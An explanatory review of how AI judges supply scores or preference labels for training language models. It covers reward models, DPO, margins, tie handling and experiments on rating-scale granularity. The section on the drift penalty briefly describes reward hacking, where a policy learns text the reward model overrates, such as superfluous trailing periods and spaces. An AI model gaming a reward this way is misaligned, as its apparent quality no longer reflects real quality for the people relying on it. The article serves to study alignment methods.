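# Fine-Grained AI Rewards and AI Preference Judgments in Language Model Alignment

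## How one language model supervises the training of another

In AI feedback, one language model judges the responses of another to guide the second model's training. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that labels its responses is called the judge. Developers adopted AI feedback because human labels, the earlier source of these judgments, are expensive and slow to collect.

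A judge model can give a single response a number, such as 7 out of 10, called an AI score, or it can pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, which produces an AI preference label. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued that scores are better supervision because a preference label doesn't record how much better the winner is, or whether the two responses are equally good. Later researchers have argued the reverse. Both kinds of label are used in training methods that were first built for human labels.

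### Learning from human comparisons

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but answers questions badly. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model. Its output names George W. Bush, then goes on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, internet gambling law and the numbering of calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives only the name and the dates of the two terms.

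Developers call this further training fine-tuning. It usually starts with imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce good example responses token by token. Imitation teaches the model the format of an answer, but little about what to avoid or which of two passable answers is better. For many tasks, people also find it far easier to recognize a good response than to write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses rather than individual tokens. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI used it to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows written instructions.

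The first of RLHF's three steps is to collect labels. People read several responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

Next, developers fit a reward model to those labels. This is a language model with a modified output layer, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. The link between rewards and human choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests:

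P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards predict an even split. A lead of 1 predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. Only the difference counts: adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward from such a model has no natural zero. Fitting means minimizing this loss, averaged over all the labeled pairs:

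loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

A reward model's loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if the chosen response scores two points lower. Once trained, the model can assign a reward to any response, including ones no person has read.

The last step trains the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward what scored well. What the algorithm tries to maximize is

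average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the model it started as. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without some such penalty, a policy tends to produce text that the reward model overrates, a failure called reward hacking. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, saw what may have been a mild case even with the penalty. Their trained policies often added superfluous periods and spaces to the ends of summaries, and the team had to remove these before human evaluation.

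A raw reward is hard to learn from, because a 7 might be the best that anyone could do on one prompt and a poor result on another. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline. In a common version the policy writes K responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response i is its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_K) / K

If four responses score 4, 6, 7 and 7, the average is 6 and the advantages are −2, 0, 1 and 1. A standard policy-gradient update makes the last two responses more likely and the first one less likely. If all four score 7, every advantage is zero, so that prompt changes the policy only through the drift penalty.

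Many systems also rescale the advantages. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Lambert points out that this gives more influence to prompts on which the responses' rewards barely differ. In a group of four, for example, rewards of 7, 7, 7 and 8 and rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 10 both become about −0.58 for each of the three lower-scoring responses and 1.73 for the highest. If a judge recorded a large margin (how much better one response is than another), the division can erase it before the policy learns from it.

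### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, uses the same pairs and skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra that Lambert works through in full. The penalized objective above has an exact solution. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, that equation tells us what reward any given policy implies. The implied reward of a response is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that last term, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting the implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves

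loss = −log sigmoid( β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

where π is the policy's probability for a response and π₀ the starting model's. In words, training raises the chosen response, relative to where it started, by more than the rejected one. The policy serves as its own reward model. Nothing in the formula records the margin: a pair with a narrow winner and a pair with an overwhelming one enter the loss in the same way.

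### Replacing the human with a judge

Preference training needs a label for which response is better, but the label doesn't have to come from a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers the first response with the probability that an AI does. The important questions are then how closely the AI's preferences match human judgment and how its biases affect the trained policy.

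Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, was the first large documented use of the idea. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, the constitution, and used it in two stages. In the first, a model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft in light of a principle, and revises it, sometimes over several rounds. The developers then fine-tune the model on the final versions. In the second, a judge model reads a prompt, some principles and two answers marked (A) and (B), and selects the answer that better fits the principles. Early judges gave no explanation, so the developers checked which letter, A or B, the judge made more probable as the next token. They trained a reward model on those choices and then proceeded as in RLHF. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) records that only the harmlessness labels came from a model, while the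 helpfulness labels still came from people.

The Anthropic paper named the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) but did not directly compare AI labels with human ones. Lee and colleagues at Google made that comparison by training small policies on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, once with human preference labels and once with labels from a much larger model, PaLM 2 L. Human evaluators preferred the AI-labeled policy's summaries to those of its starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-labeled policy. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither gap was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue the AI labels did better, with evaluators rating 88% of responses harmless, against 76% with human labels and 64% for the starting model. Some of the gain on summaries came from length, since both trained policies wrote longer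 ones. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates fell to 59% and 61%, which suggests a smaller benefit from both methods but still leaves the two sources of labels about level.

Low cost was another major reason developers adopted AI feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human labels. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label less than a cent. AI feedback has become a default in published training recipes. Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, and NVIDIA mixes human preferences with AI feedback. Companies still pay for human data, which Lambert describes as noisy but low in bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but carry systematic biases into the policy. The main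 change since late 2024 is the use of rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria against which a judge checks a response. Rubrics have let developers apply reinforcement learning to tasks such as scientific reasoning or long research reports, where no program can check the answer.

### From label to policy by three routes

What a judge actually reads is short and rather plain. He and colleagues used a pair of prompts for summaries of posts from the website Reddit. Both open with the same definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. After that, in paraphrase, the scoring prompt runs:

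> You are an expert at rating summaries. Here is a post and a summary of it. Rate the summary from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). Score:

The comparison prompt runs:

> You are an expert at rating summaries. Here is a post and two summaries of it. Answer 1 or 2 to show which does better on the four qualities above. Preferred summary:

The judge completes the last line, and a program extracts the digit. Labels of these two kinds reach the policy by three main routes.

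The oldest method trains a reward model on a judge's preferences. Before reinforcement learning begins, the judge labels pairs of responses and developers fit the reward model to those labels. The reward model then supplies every reward. Lee and colleagues took their labels from the probabilities that the judge gave to the tokens "1" and "2", which yields a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4 instead of a single choice. They also ran each pair twice with the order swapped and averaged the results to offset position bias, a judge's tendency to choose a response because of its place in the prompt. The judge finishes labeling before reinforcement learning starts, so even a very large one may be practical. However, the reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes, because it typically learns from the starting model's responses, which the policy's responses resemble less and less. Developers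 can label new pairs and refit the reward model at intervals, but this takes time.

Online preference labeling does not use a reward model. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a judge picks one, and DPO or a similar loss updates the policy immediately. The updated policy then writes the next pair, so the labels always apply to the kind of text the policy currently produces. The method's inventors called it online AI feedback, and He and colleagues treat it as the main competing method to their own. Each pair still yields only a choice, and He and colleagues object that the judge could have conveyed more.

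Direct scoring uses the judge's score as the reward. Lee and colleagues introduced it as direct RLAIF. Their judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training. They average the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. For example, a judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives 7.4 before rescaling. Another group, He and colleagues, instead extracts the score from the judge's written answer. They turn the scores of four responses per prompt into advantages and use these to weight an imitation loss on the policy's own responses. In their experiments, this method beat online preference labeling. Direct scoring has no reward model that could become outdated, but the judge has to run on every response throughout training. Lee and colleagues switched to their smallest judge for their direct RLAIF experiments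 to save computation.

Switching from online preference labels to direct scores, as He and colleagues do it, also changes the loss function and the number of responses per prompt. A better final policy is therefore some evidence for scores, but the algorithm may account for part of the improvement. Scores can also be converted into preference labels by checking which of two responses scored higher. He and colleagues do this to measure agreement, the share of pairs on which a judge's labels match the human labels.

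### Two meanings of "fine-grained"

The term "fine-grained" has two meanings in the literature. He and colleagues use it to describe AI scores, referring to the number of values on the scale. A preference label has two values, or three if the judge may declare a tie, whereas a rating from 1 to 10 has ten. A scale with more values can show how much better one response is than another, if the judge uses them.

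The other meaning concerns how much of a response one reward covers. Zhong and colleagues sort reward models this way. An outcome-level model predicts whether a whole solution ends in the right answer, while a process-level model scores each reasoning step. A judge can also score different aspects of a response separately. The summary prompt above names four qualities and asks for a single number, but a judge could return four. Rubrics divide the assessment further. Lambert reprints a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its criteria include listing exactly five artifacts, choosing each from a different culture and period, and avoiding needless detail.

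A method can be fine-grained in how it divides a response but coarse in how it scores each part, or the reverse. Many process-level models judge each step separately but mark it only as wrong, neutral or right. A single rating from 1 to 10 allows more values but covers the whole response at once. Adding up coarse scores for many parts can also produce a fine overall scale. Ten equally weighted yes-or-no items, for example, give eleven possible totals, one more than the ten-point scale.

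## What a score records and what a preference label leaves out

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt and a judge scores them 9, 8, 8 and 3. The scores rank the responses, with the two 8s tied. They also record margins, since the best response is one point above the next two and six above the last. Because the scale has a fixed top and bottom, each score indicates how good a response is, so three of these are good and one is poor.

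A preference label on one pair gives only the order, so the 9 against an 8 gets the same label as the 9 against the 3. A judge that must always pick a winner will pick one between the two 8s, and nothing marks that label as arbitrary. Allowing ties avoids this problem, but a tie between two 8s still looks the same as a tie between two 2s. According to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), developers typically discard ties or map them to a neutral label.

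The differences also affect training. In the table below, the judge compared all six pairs without ties, and each response's reward is its number of wins. The advantages are calculated with GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Response | Score | Advantage from scores | Wins | Advantage from wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.85 | 3 | 1.34 |
| B | 8 | 0.43 | 2 | 0.45 |
| C | 8 | 0.43 | 1 | −0.45 |
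| D | 3 | −1.71 | 0 | −1.34 |

B and C are equally good, yet training on wins makes B more likely and C less likely. If the judge breaks ties at random, this error averages out over many groups and only adds noise. If it consistently favors one kind of response, such as the longer one, the policy learns that preference. Counting a tie as half a win for each side gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This treats B and C alike but still loses the margins, because D is now only as far below the middle as A is above it.

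Scores lose information too when they are converted to advantages. Suppose the judge scores four weak responses to a second prompt 3, 2, 2 and 1. Their advantages are also 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The response scored 3 gets a stronger push upward than the response scored 9 got in the first group, where a 3 was the worst result. Subtracting the average removes the overall level of the scores, and dividing by the spread removes the size of the gaps, so a two-point range (2.83 after division) ends up wider than a six-point range (2.56). Without the division, the advantages would be 2, 1, 1 and −4 in the first group and 1, 0, 0 and −1 in the second, which keeps the margins but not the level. A developer who wants to use the level has to do so elsewhere, for example by dropping prompts on which every response scores badly.

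### Upper limits in bits

Information theory gives a rough way to compare the labels. A label with n possible values can hold at most log₂ n bits. This limit is 1 bit for a binary preference label, about 1.6 bits for one that allows ties, and about 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10. For the group of four, the scores can hold up to about 13.3 bits in total. Six forced choices could hold up to 6 bits, but a consistent judge's choices must match one of 24 possible orderings, which limits them to about 4.6 bits.

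These are limits on how much information the format can carry, and a judge reaches them only by using every value equally often, which judges rarely do. A judge that gives an 8 to 70% of responses and splits the rest evenly between 7 and 9 produces about 1.2 bits per score. The count also includes noise, so rolling a ten-sided die would produce the full 3.3 bits while recording nothing about the response. A useful measurement therefore has to capture how much information a label carries about something else.

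The survey made one such measurement on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compare two responses, rate the strength of their preference and explain it in writing. It used simple classifiers to predict the majority's preferred response from one annotator's labels. The direction of that annotator's preference carried most of the available information, and the strength rating added only a modest amount. However, the target was a binary label, which holds at most 1 bit of information, and the strength rating could help only by showing how likely the annotator was to be in the majority.

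A second measurement from the same survey is more relevant to margins. The annotators' written reasons provided about 0.89 bits of information about the strength rating beyond what the direction of the preference gave. This fell to roughly zero when the analysts shuffled the reasons among annotators, so the strength ratings were not arbitrary. But the same person wrote the reason and gave the rating, so the result shows that annotators were consistent with themselves, without establishing whether they were right.

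### How Bradley-Terry recovers margins from disagreement

A reward model trained on binary labels still produces gaps of different sizes, and they have to come from somewhere. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

r_A − r_B = log( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the share of labels that favor A. A 73% share, for example, implies a gap of about 1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved the general version. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to matching those shares as closely as the model can, and if some set of rewards reproduces them exactly, the best-fitting model does too. The margin is thus an inference from how often the labels disagree.

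If the judge always answers the same way, a hundred comparisons of the 9 with an 8 and a hundred of the 9 with the 3 both come out 100 to 0, and the formula gives an infinite gap in both cases. In training, the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, from 0.0067 at a lead of 5 to 0.00005 at a lead of 10, so no finite gap minimizes it. The size of the gap then depends on when training stops and on whatever else constrains the model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, whose predicted probabilities converge to 1 while their score margins grow excessively.

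A somewhat noisy judge can be more informative than a perfectly consistent one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showing that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise reveal the size of reward differences, whereas noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards. They add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

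Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a response in real datasets usually appears in only one comparison, so no pair has a share of wins to measure. A reward model has to pool pairs that it represents similarly, and if their labels conflict, it estimates a small gap in score. This can happen even when the judge is perfectly consistent, if the judge responds to features that the reward model doesn't capture. The small gap then reflects those missing features and may have little to do with how much better the judge found the preferred response.

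Even plentiful disagreement among labels has more than one explanation. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that choice probabilities identify only the reward gap between two responses divided by the amount of noise. A 73% win rate fits a gap of 1 with noise of 1 as well as a gap of 5 with noise of 5. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds inattention and default choices as explanations, and proves that for any proposed set of rewards there are defaults that would produce the same data. Position bias is one such default. Suppose a judge picks the first response 73% of the time when both are equally good. If the order is never swapped, its labels look the same as those for a real gap of 1 with noise of 1. Swapping the order would distinguish the two explanations, which more labels in the same order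 or a larger reward model can't do.

Comparisons also don't record how good a group of responses is overall, since Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that the data relate the rewards of two items only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, so there is usually no chain between responses to different prompts. The comparisons therefore don't show that the group scored 3, 2, 2, 1 is worse than the group scored 9, 8, 8, 3. A reward model will still assign levels to both groups, but only by generalizing. Comparing responses to different prompts would connect the groups, and Sun and colleagues found no inherent reason to avoid it.

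### Soft labels and margin losses

A judge can convey more than a winner without giving up comparisons. Soft labels do this by recording a probability q that the first response is better. Besides reading q from the judge's token probabilities, a developer can ask the same question several times and average the answers, or ask the judge to state a numerical preference, as *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. The loss then becomes

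loss = −q log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

This loss is minimized at a finite gap of log(q / (1 − q)). For a label of 0.5, that gap is zero, so a tie no longer has to be labeled as a preference for one response.

If the judge of the same four responses gives the 9 a 70% chance of beating either 8, each 8 a 50% chance of beating the other, and each of these three a 99% chance of beating the 3, the expected numbers of wins are 2.39, 1.79, 1.79 and 0.03. These give advantages of 1.01, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.66, close to the score-based advantages of 0.85, 0.43, 0.43 and −1.71. With a judge like this one, most of the loss came from forcing a choice, and little came from comparing responses.

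The weakness of soft labels is that they record confidence, and a judge can be very confident about a trivial difference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two responses that are identical except for an obvious spelling error. Nearly everyone picks the response without the error, just as nearly everyone picks accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, so the two pairs get about the same soft label. Soft labels also add little information when a judge's probabilities are almost always near 0 or 1, because they are then almost the same as binary labels.

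A margin loss uses a separate statement of strength. It subtracts a required lead m from the gap:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Suppose the margin m is half the difference in scores, and the reward model currently gives the winner a lead of 1. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31 for every pair. With the margin, the loss is 0.47 for the 9 against an 8 and 2.13 for the 9 against the 3, so training increases the lead much more strongly in the second pair. A margin can be added to DPO's loss in the same way. A margin loss sets no upper bound on the gap, since the loss continues to fall once the lead exceeds m. A squared loss on the difference between the predicted and stated gaps sets a target and penalizes overshooting it.

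Khorasani and colleagues combined margins with a scale learned for each prompt, intended to account for preferences being more uncertain on some prompts than others. Their best variant also divided each response's implied reward by its length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the human strength ratings in HelpSteer3, this variant beat ordinary DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of prompts when a separate reward model scored the responses. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses, its length-corrected win rate against a fixed reference was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. These gains are sizable, but the variant combined three changes, so the results don't show how much the margins contributed.

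Knowing how strong each preference is can also make up for missing comparisons. If A is much better than D but only slightly better than B, then B is better than D, even if nobody compared them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea without asking people for numerical ratings. It ranks comparisons by indirect signs of strength, such as how quickly a person answered, and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. In simulations, this matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83% of the data.

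The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties. Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967 by adding a threshold that makes ties likely when the two responses have similar scores. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) modified DPO to handle ties.

### When differences between scores work better than scores

Some developers collect scores and then train on pairs anyway. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, asked when this helps. In their setup each prompt has several responses, and each response has a noisy score:

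score = f(prompt, response) + b(prompt) + noise

The first term is the part a reward model should learn. The second is an offset that is the same for every response to a prompt. A judge biased against a topic might take two points off every response about it, turning scores of 9, 8, 8, and 3 into 7, 6, 6, and 1.

Two ways to fit the reward model were compared. Pointwise regression minimizes the squared error between the predicted reward and the score of each response. Pairwise regression takes two responses to the same prompt and minimizes the squared error between the predicted difference in reward and the actual difference in scores. If both scores are two points low, such as 7 and 6 instead of 9 and 8, the difference is still 1, so the offset doesn't affect pairwise regression. In pointwise regression, the model has to fit the offset too. If it can't, the resulting error can distort its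 estimates of the gaps between responses, and collecting more data may not remove that error.

But differencing can discard useful information. Suppose quality depends mainly on one trait, and responses to the same prompt nearly always match on that trait. Differences within a prompt are then mostly noise, while the raw scores still allow comparisons between prompts whose responses have the trait and prompts whose responses lack it. Lee, Kim and colleagues proved that for linear reward models, neither pointwise nor pairwise regression has the better guarantee in every case. When their simulation had no offset, pointwise regression chose better responses in every run that included the rarer kind of response. When that kind made up 2% of the sample, pairwise regression overtook pointwise regression as the offset grew.

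They also tested language model responses, fitting linear reward models to the internal representations of responses to 800 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models. The fitted models then chose responses to 200 new prompts. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, pairwise regression did significantly better for all three sources of scores. With 512, it reduced the gap between the chosen response and the best available one by 10% to 24%. He and colleagues scored only four responses per prompt during training, so the result may not carry over to groups that small.

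Pairwise regression uses the numerical difference between scores, so it keeps both margins and ties, and its results are not direct evidence for preference labels. Only one supplementary experiment, on mathematical reasoning, replaced the differences with binary preferences. That version reached more correct final answers than pointwise regression, though the theory doesn't cover it. The work also suggests that an offset needn't affect a policy trained directly on scores, because the advantage already subtracts the group's average, which cancels the offset just as the pairwise difference does.

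### Whether alignment needs cardinal feedback

The strongest case against preference labels is a theorem by Whitfill and Slocum, who argue that alignment needs cardinal feedback, meaning numbers that measure how much better one response is than another. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another slightly improves the wording on two others. Comparisons favor the second model by two to one. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each wording improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

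The proof generalizes the example. It uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Their comparison data are identical, so any training algorithm gives them both the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them. Therefore, no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always find the model a developer would prefer.

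This matters only if training has to trade one prompt against another, which it probably does. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although some of that could have other causes. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same winner. That is correct for choosing the best of several finished responses, but not for RLHF's penalized objective, whose best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β). With β equal to 1, a one-point lead multiplies a response's probability relative to its rival's by 2.7, and a six-point lead multiplies it by about 400.

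A more serious limit on the theorem is that it covers only comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. If each developer could compare the two whole models, a single choice would settle the matter. Choices between gambles also avoid this limit, and Skalse and colleagues proved that they determine rewards up to a shift and a scale. A judge could be offered either the 8 for certain or a gamble between the 9 and the 3. If the judge becomes indifferent when the chance of the 9 reaches five in six, the step from 8 to 9 is worth one fifth of the step from 3 to 8. A series of such choices therefore yields margins. A policy can also do well without being the best possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) accepts that comparisons can't identify the best response exactly, but notes that a policy trained on them may still come close.

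The theorem also assumes labels without noise, so it doesn't rule out using Bradley-Terry to recover margins from noisy labels. Whitfill and Slocum respond with the spelling example and the fact that most pairs have only one label, and both points are sound. They also object that Bradley-Terry implies a logistic distribution, which the strengths people reported don't follow. This is weaker evidence, because the model restricts how choices vary on one pair but doesn't restrict how gaps are distributed across pairs.

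The remedy was to ask labelers how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgments, which reportedly took 6 to 10% longer than plain comparisons. The method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a labeler in every case, and that labelers would pay what they say. On a small set labeled more than once, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time.

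In the clearest test, labelers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that they could judge which model was better overall. A version of DPO fitted to the payments favored the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In full training on the payment data, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. The payment version did better when larger payments counted for more, at 56.7% against 52.8%, but worse on matters of style. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, which compares responses with GPT-4's, was 5.9%, against 3.8% for ordinary DPO. Its advantage was much larger in a simulated test, with a 50% higher average reward, but the training labels in that test were exact margins from a reward model. The simulated result supports the value of accurate margins but does not address the difficulty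 of getting them.

A judge's scores from 1 to 10 may still not be the cardinal feedback the argument requires. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales because a 5 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times as good as a 1. Their mathematics allows a different offset for each prompt but requires the same unit everywhere, so a one-point gain must be worth as much on a medical question as on a request for a poem. There is little reason to expect a judge that sees one response at a time to keep that unit constant. Even if it did, dividing the scores by each group's standard deviation would give every prompt its own unit again. A developer who wants to use scores to settle trade-offs between prompts therefore needs both a judge with a stable scale and an algorithm that preserves that scale.

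## How finely AI judges use a rating scale

An AI judge that can give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 leaves most of those values unused. To learn how much detail the scale captures in practice, a developer has to examine the scores the judge gives.

Counting the different values that appear is a poor measure, because a value used once counts as much as a value used thousands of times. A better one starts from ties. Take two responses at random and ask how likely they are to have the same score. If a judge gives value i to a share p_i of all responses, then

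tie probability = p_1² + p_2² + … + p_n²

effective levels = 1 / tie probability

A judge that uses five values equally often has a tie probability of 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, which gives it five effective levels. The judge in the earlier example, which gives 70% of responses an 8 and splits the rest evenly between 7 and 9, has a tie probability of 0.535, or 1.9 effective levels, whether the prompt's scale has ten values or a hundred.

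### Five formats and three judges

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) measured effective levels for five scoring formats. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) used each format to score the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several language models answer each prompt. Every format named the same four qualities (helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity). The judges answered without reasoning first, using greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely answer.

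In three formats, the judge sees one response and accepts or rejects it, rates it from 1 to 5, or scores it from 0 to 100, depending on the format. In the anchored format, the judge compares each response with one fixed response to the same prompt, chosen from the upper middle of the group. In the tournament, the judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt once. Both comparative formats allow five verdicts, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. The tournament converts each verdict to a win probability, such as 0.88 for a clear win and 0.5 for a tie. A response's score is the average of its win probabilities.

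The ranges below cover the three judges. The last column gives the share of prompts on which two or more responses tied for the best score.

| Format | Values offered | Values used | Effective levels | Tied for best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 33–37 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |
| Anchored | 5 | 5 | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% |
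| Tournament | computed | 56–66 | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% |

The 0–100 scale has twenty times as many values as the 1–5 scale but only two to three times as many effective levels. An entropy-based count, which gives more weight to rarely used values, is slightly higher, at 9.1 to 12.4 levels for the 0–100 scale and 3.8 to 4.4 for the 1–5 scale. Much of the loss comes from judges choosing round numbers. Multiples of five made up 99.6% of DeepSeek's scores, 95.9% of Qwen's and 74.7% of Nemotron's. Four values (85, 75, 65 and 45) accounted for 70% of DeepSeek's scores.

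Across the fifteen combinations of format and judge, the format explained 97% of the variation in tie probability and the judge explained 0.4%. Part of the format's effect is arithmetic, since two random responses must tie at least half the time on a two-value scale. A 0–100 scale doesn't force such frequent ties, but all three judges used only 7 to 10% of its capacity.

Ties matter most among the highest-scoring responses, because a developer wants to pick the best one. With accept-or-reject judgments, several responses tied for best on more than three quarters of the prompts, so the pick among them was random. The 0–100 scale produced fewer ties for best, but more than its number of effective levels suggests. DeepSeek's 0–100 scores have seven effective levels, yet the best score was tied on 45% of prompts. If seven values were equally common and four responses to a prompt were scored independently,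 the best score would be tied about 27% of the time. Common scores such as 85 lie toward the top of the scale, which makes ties for best more likely, and responses to the same prompt are probably more alike than responses drawn from the whole pool. The number of effective levels measured over a dataset can therefore overstate how well a judge separates the responses that training compares.

More levels also don't guarantee more information. The tournament had by far the most levels, but its top-scored response was also a top response in the reference (UltraFeedback's own GPT-4 scores, not human labels) only 54% of the time with DeepSeek and Qwen, and 38% with Nemotron. Choosing at random would pick a top response 36% of the time. One cause of the low agreement was position bias, which the tournament's schedule did not balance. Nemotron agreed least with the reference even though its scores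 departed most from multiples of five.

Among the single-response formats, finer scales helped the judges pick better responses. DeepSeek's top choice matched the reference on 51% of prompts with accept or reject, 58% with the 1–5 scale and 61% with the 0–100 scale, and Qwen's results were almost the same. For these two judges, most of the improvement came from having five values instead of two. Nemotron improved only with the 0–100 scale, from 48% to 54%.

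### How Kendall's tau-b hides ties

A developer who compared these formats using Kendall's tau-b, a common measure of rank correlation, would reach the opposite conclusion. DeepSeek's tau-b against the reference was 0.55 for accept-or-reject judgments, 0.53 for the 1–5 scale and 0.52 for the 0–100 scale.

Gondara and colleagues explain the reversal with three responses whose true order is a, b, c. A judge accepts a and b and rejects c. Of the three pairs, it orders two correctly and ties the third. A simpler measure, tau-a, takes the correctly ordered pairs minus the wrongly ordered ones and divides by the number of pairs:

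tau-a = (2 − 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67

Tau-b divides by a smaller number. It multiplies the number of pairs that the judge separated (2) by the number that the reference separated (3), and takes the square root:

tau-b = (2 − 0) / √(2 × 3) ≈ 0.82

The tie between a and b shrinks the denominator and raises the result. But a developer who wants the best response must choose between a and b at random, and will be wrong half the time. Tau-a counts the tied pair as zero, which is the average result of a random choice. On tau-a, DeepSeek's formats score 0.22, 0.34 and 0.38, with the 0–100 scale first.

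### Training on the selected responses

In the same experiment, Gondara and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the responses that DeepSeek scored highest. For each format, they kept the best-scored response to each prompt, breaking ties at random, and then kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on random selections, selections of the longest responses, and the full pool. Three runs of each produced 66 models. Four other judges then compared each model's answers to 300 new prompts with the highest-rated responses in UltraFeedback.

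Selecting data by AI ratings worked better than selecting it at random. When half the prompts were kept, selection by 1–5 ratings raised the win rate by 5 to 11 percentage points over random selection, depending on which of four judges did the evaluation. The gain was 4 to 9 points for the 0–100 scale and 3 to 9 for accept or reject. No format clearly beat another under more than one judge. Accept or reject did worse than the 1–5 scale in all twelve comparisons and worse than the 0–100 scale in eleven, but the differences were small.

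The design could not reliably detect differences that small. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 to 5 points, and its confidence intervals rule out only differences between formats larger than about 6 to 11 points, depending on the judge. It would probably have missed a real two-point advantage for finer scores.

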